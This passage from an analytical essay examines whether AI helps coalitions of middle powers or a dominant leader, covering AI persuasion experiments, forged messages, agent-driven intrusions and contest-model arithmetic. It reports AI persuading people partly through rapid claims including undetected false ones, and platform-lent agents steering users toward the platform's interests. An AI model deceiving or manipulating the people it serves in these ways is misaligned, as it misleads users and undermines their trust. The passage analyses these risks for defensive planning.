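Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a projection. They note that during Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. That campaign depended on human staff, and AI could remove some of its limits. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, predicts that effective operations will still rely on local networks of people. An opponent without such contacts may therefore find a distant coalition harder to divide.

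There is better evidence that AI can persuade people once it has their attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI moved people's views on British policy questions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7.

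AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. It seems to persuade mainly by making many factual claims quickly, and participants were bad at noticing the false ones. This suggests that officials should limit the length of proposals and take time to check them before a vote, although the experiments didn't involve officials.

AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This may not protect a coalition much, because an opponent that wants to stop a treaty needs the effect to last only until the vote. The opponent would have more trouble reaching enough people. If 2 percent of a country's voters had such a conversation and responded like the participants, average opinion would move by only about a quarter of a point. An opponent might achieve more by targeting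 a few dozen undecided legislators, but nobody has tested AI persuasion on them.

Forged messages could do damage even without a persuasive argument. A fake warning from one member's CERT might cause the others to block that member's network, and a fake resignation letter might convince them that the pact was collapsing. They would then accept a lower price for leaving, as in the model of conditional pledges. Digital signatures can show whether a message came from the right account, but not whether an intruder controls that account. Members therefore need a second way to confirm urgent requests, such as a call to a known number. These checks add to the 12 hours that AI drafting doesn't shorten.

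Members may also have to rely on an opponent's tools. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends them. Platform agents are convenient but may steer users toward what suits the platform. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could decide which positions it will argue for.

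If the leader ran the AI mediator for a coalition's private talks, it could learn which members would be easiest to win over with a separate deal. A coalition can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Such a model is probably good enough for mediation, since the Habermas Machine got its results with 2024 technology.

### Whether cheaper coordination helps the leader more

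A single owner can give thousands of AI agents the same goal without bargaining with any of them. The person behind the print-server attack used agents to break into 11 organizations in 26 seconds, faster than any alliance could approve a joint response. If AI makes coordination easier for everyone, it may therefore help the stronger opponent more than it helps a coalition.

Coase's argument suggests the opposite. Firms avoid much bargaining by giving orders, so when bargaining becomes easier, groups of independent actors should gain on them. A leader that already coordinates well has little to gain from the change. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) takes a middle position, in which the same technology can spread gains widely or concentrate them, depending on the institutions around it.

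Under the contest formula, the benefit a coalition gets from using AI to coordinate depends on whether AI also reduces the leader's coordination losses, but it is small in both cases below. Suppose a coalition has 30 units of resources and loses 20 percent of them to coordination, while a leader has 20 units and loses 10 percent. The coalition then has 24 effective units against 18, and a 57 percent chance of success when m = 1. If AI cuts the coalition's losses by 36 percent and eliminates the leader's, the coalition has 26.2 effective units against 20, and its chance is still 57 percent. If the leader had lost nothing to begin with, the same cut would have raised the coalition's chance from 55 to 57 percent.

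The number of agents matters far more. Before AI, a leader that wanted to double its operations had to find and supervise skilled people. If it can now double its effective resources by buying computing power, the coalition has 26.2 units against the leader's 40, and the coalition's chance of winning falls to 40 percent. The coalition can buy agents too, but middle powers have far fewer chips and usually weaker models. The objection is therefore right that AI may favor a single owner, but mainly because the owner needs fewer people, not because it has less bargaining to do.

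Agents with one owner may still coordinate poorly. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a warning in *California Management Review* about an "Illusion of Efficiency", in which companies add agents and create new coordination failures. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once. These weaknesses slow a leader down only if its agents fail often enough to need supervision.

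A coalition can get some of the leader's speed by authorizing the hub in advance to send patches and block addresses, much as Ukraine authorized Microsoft to turn on a protection remotely. The members would still need weeks or months to agree on what the hub may do. They would also have to protect the hub unusually well, because a forged order would reach all thirty networks as quickly as a real one.
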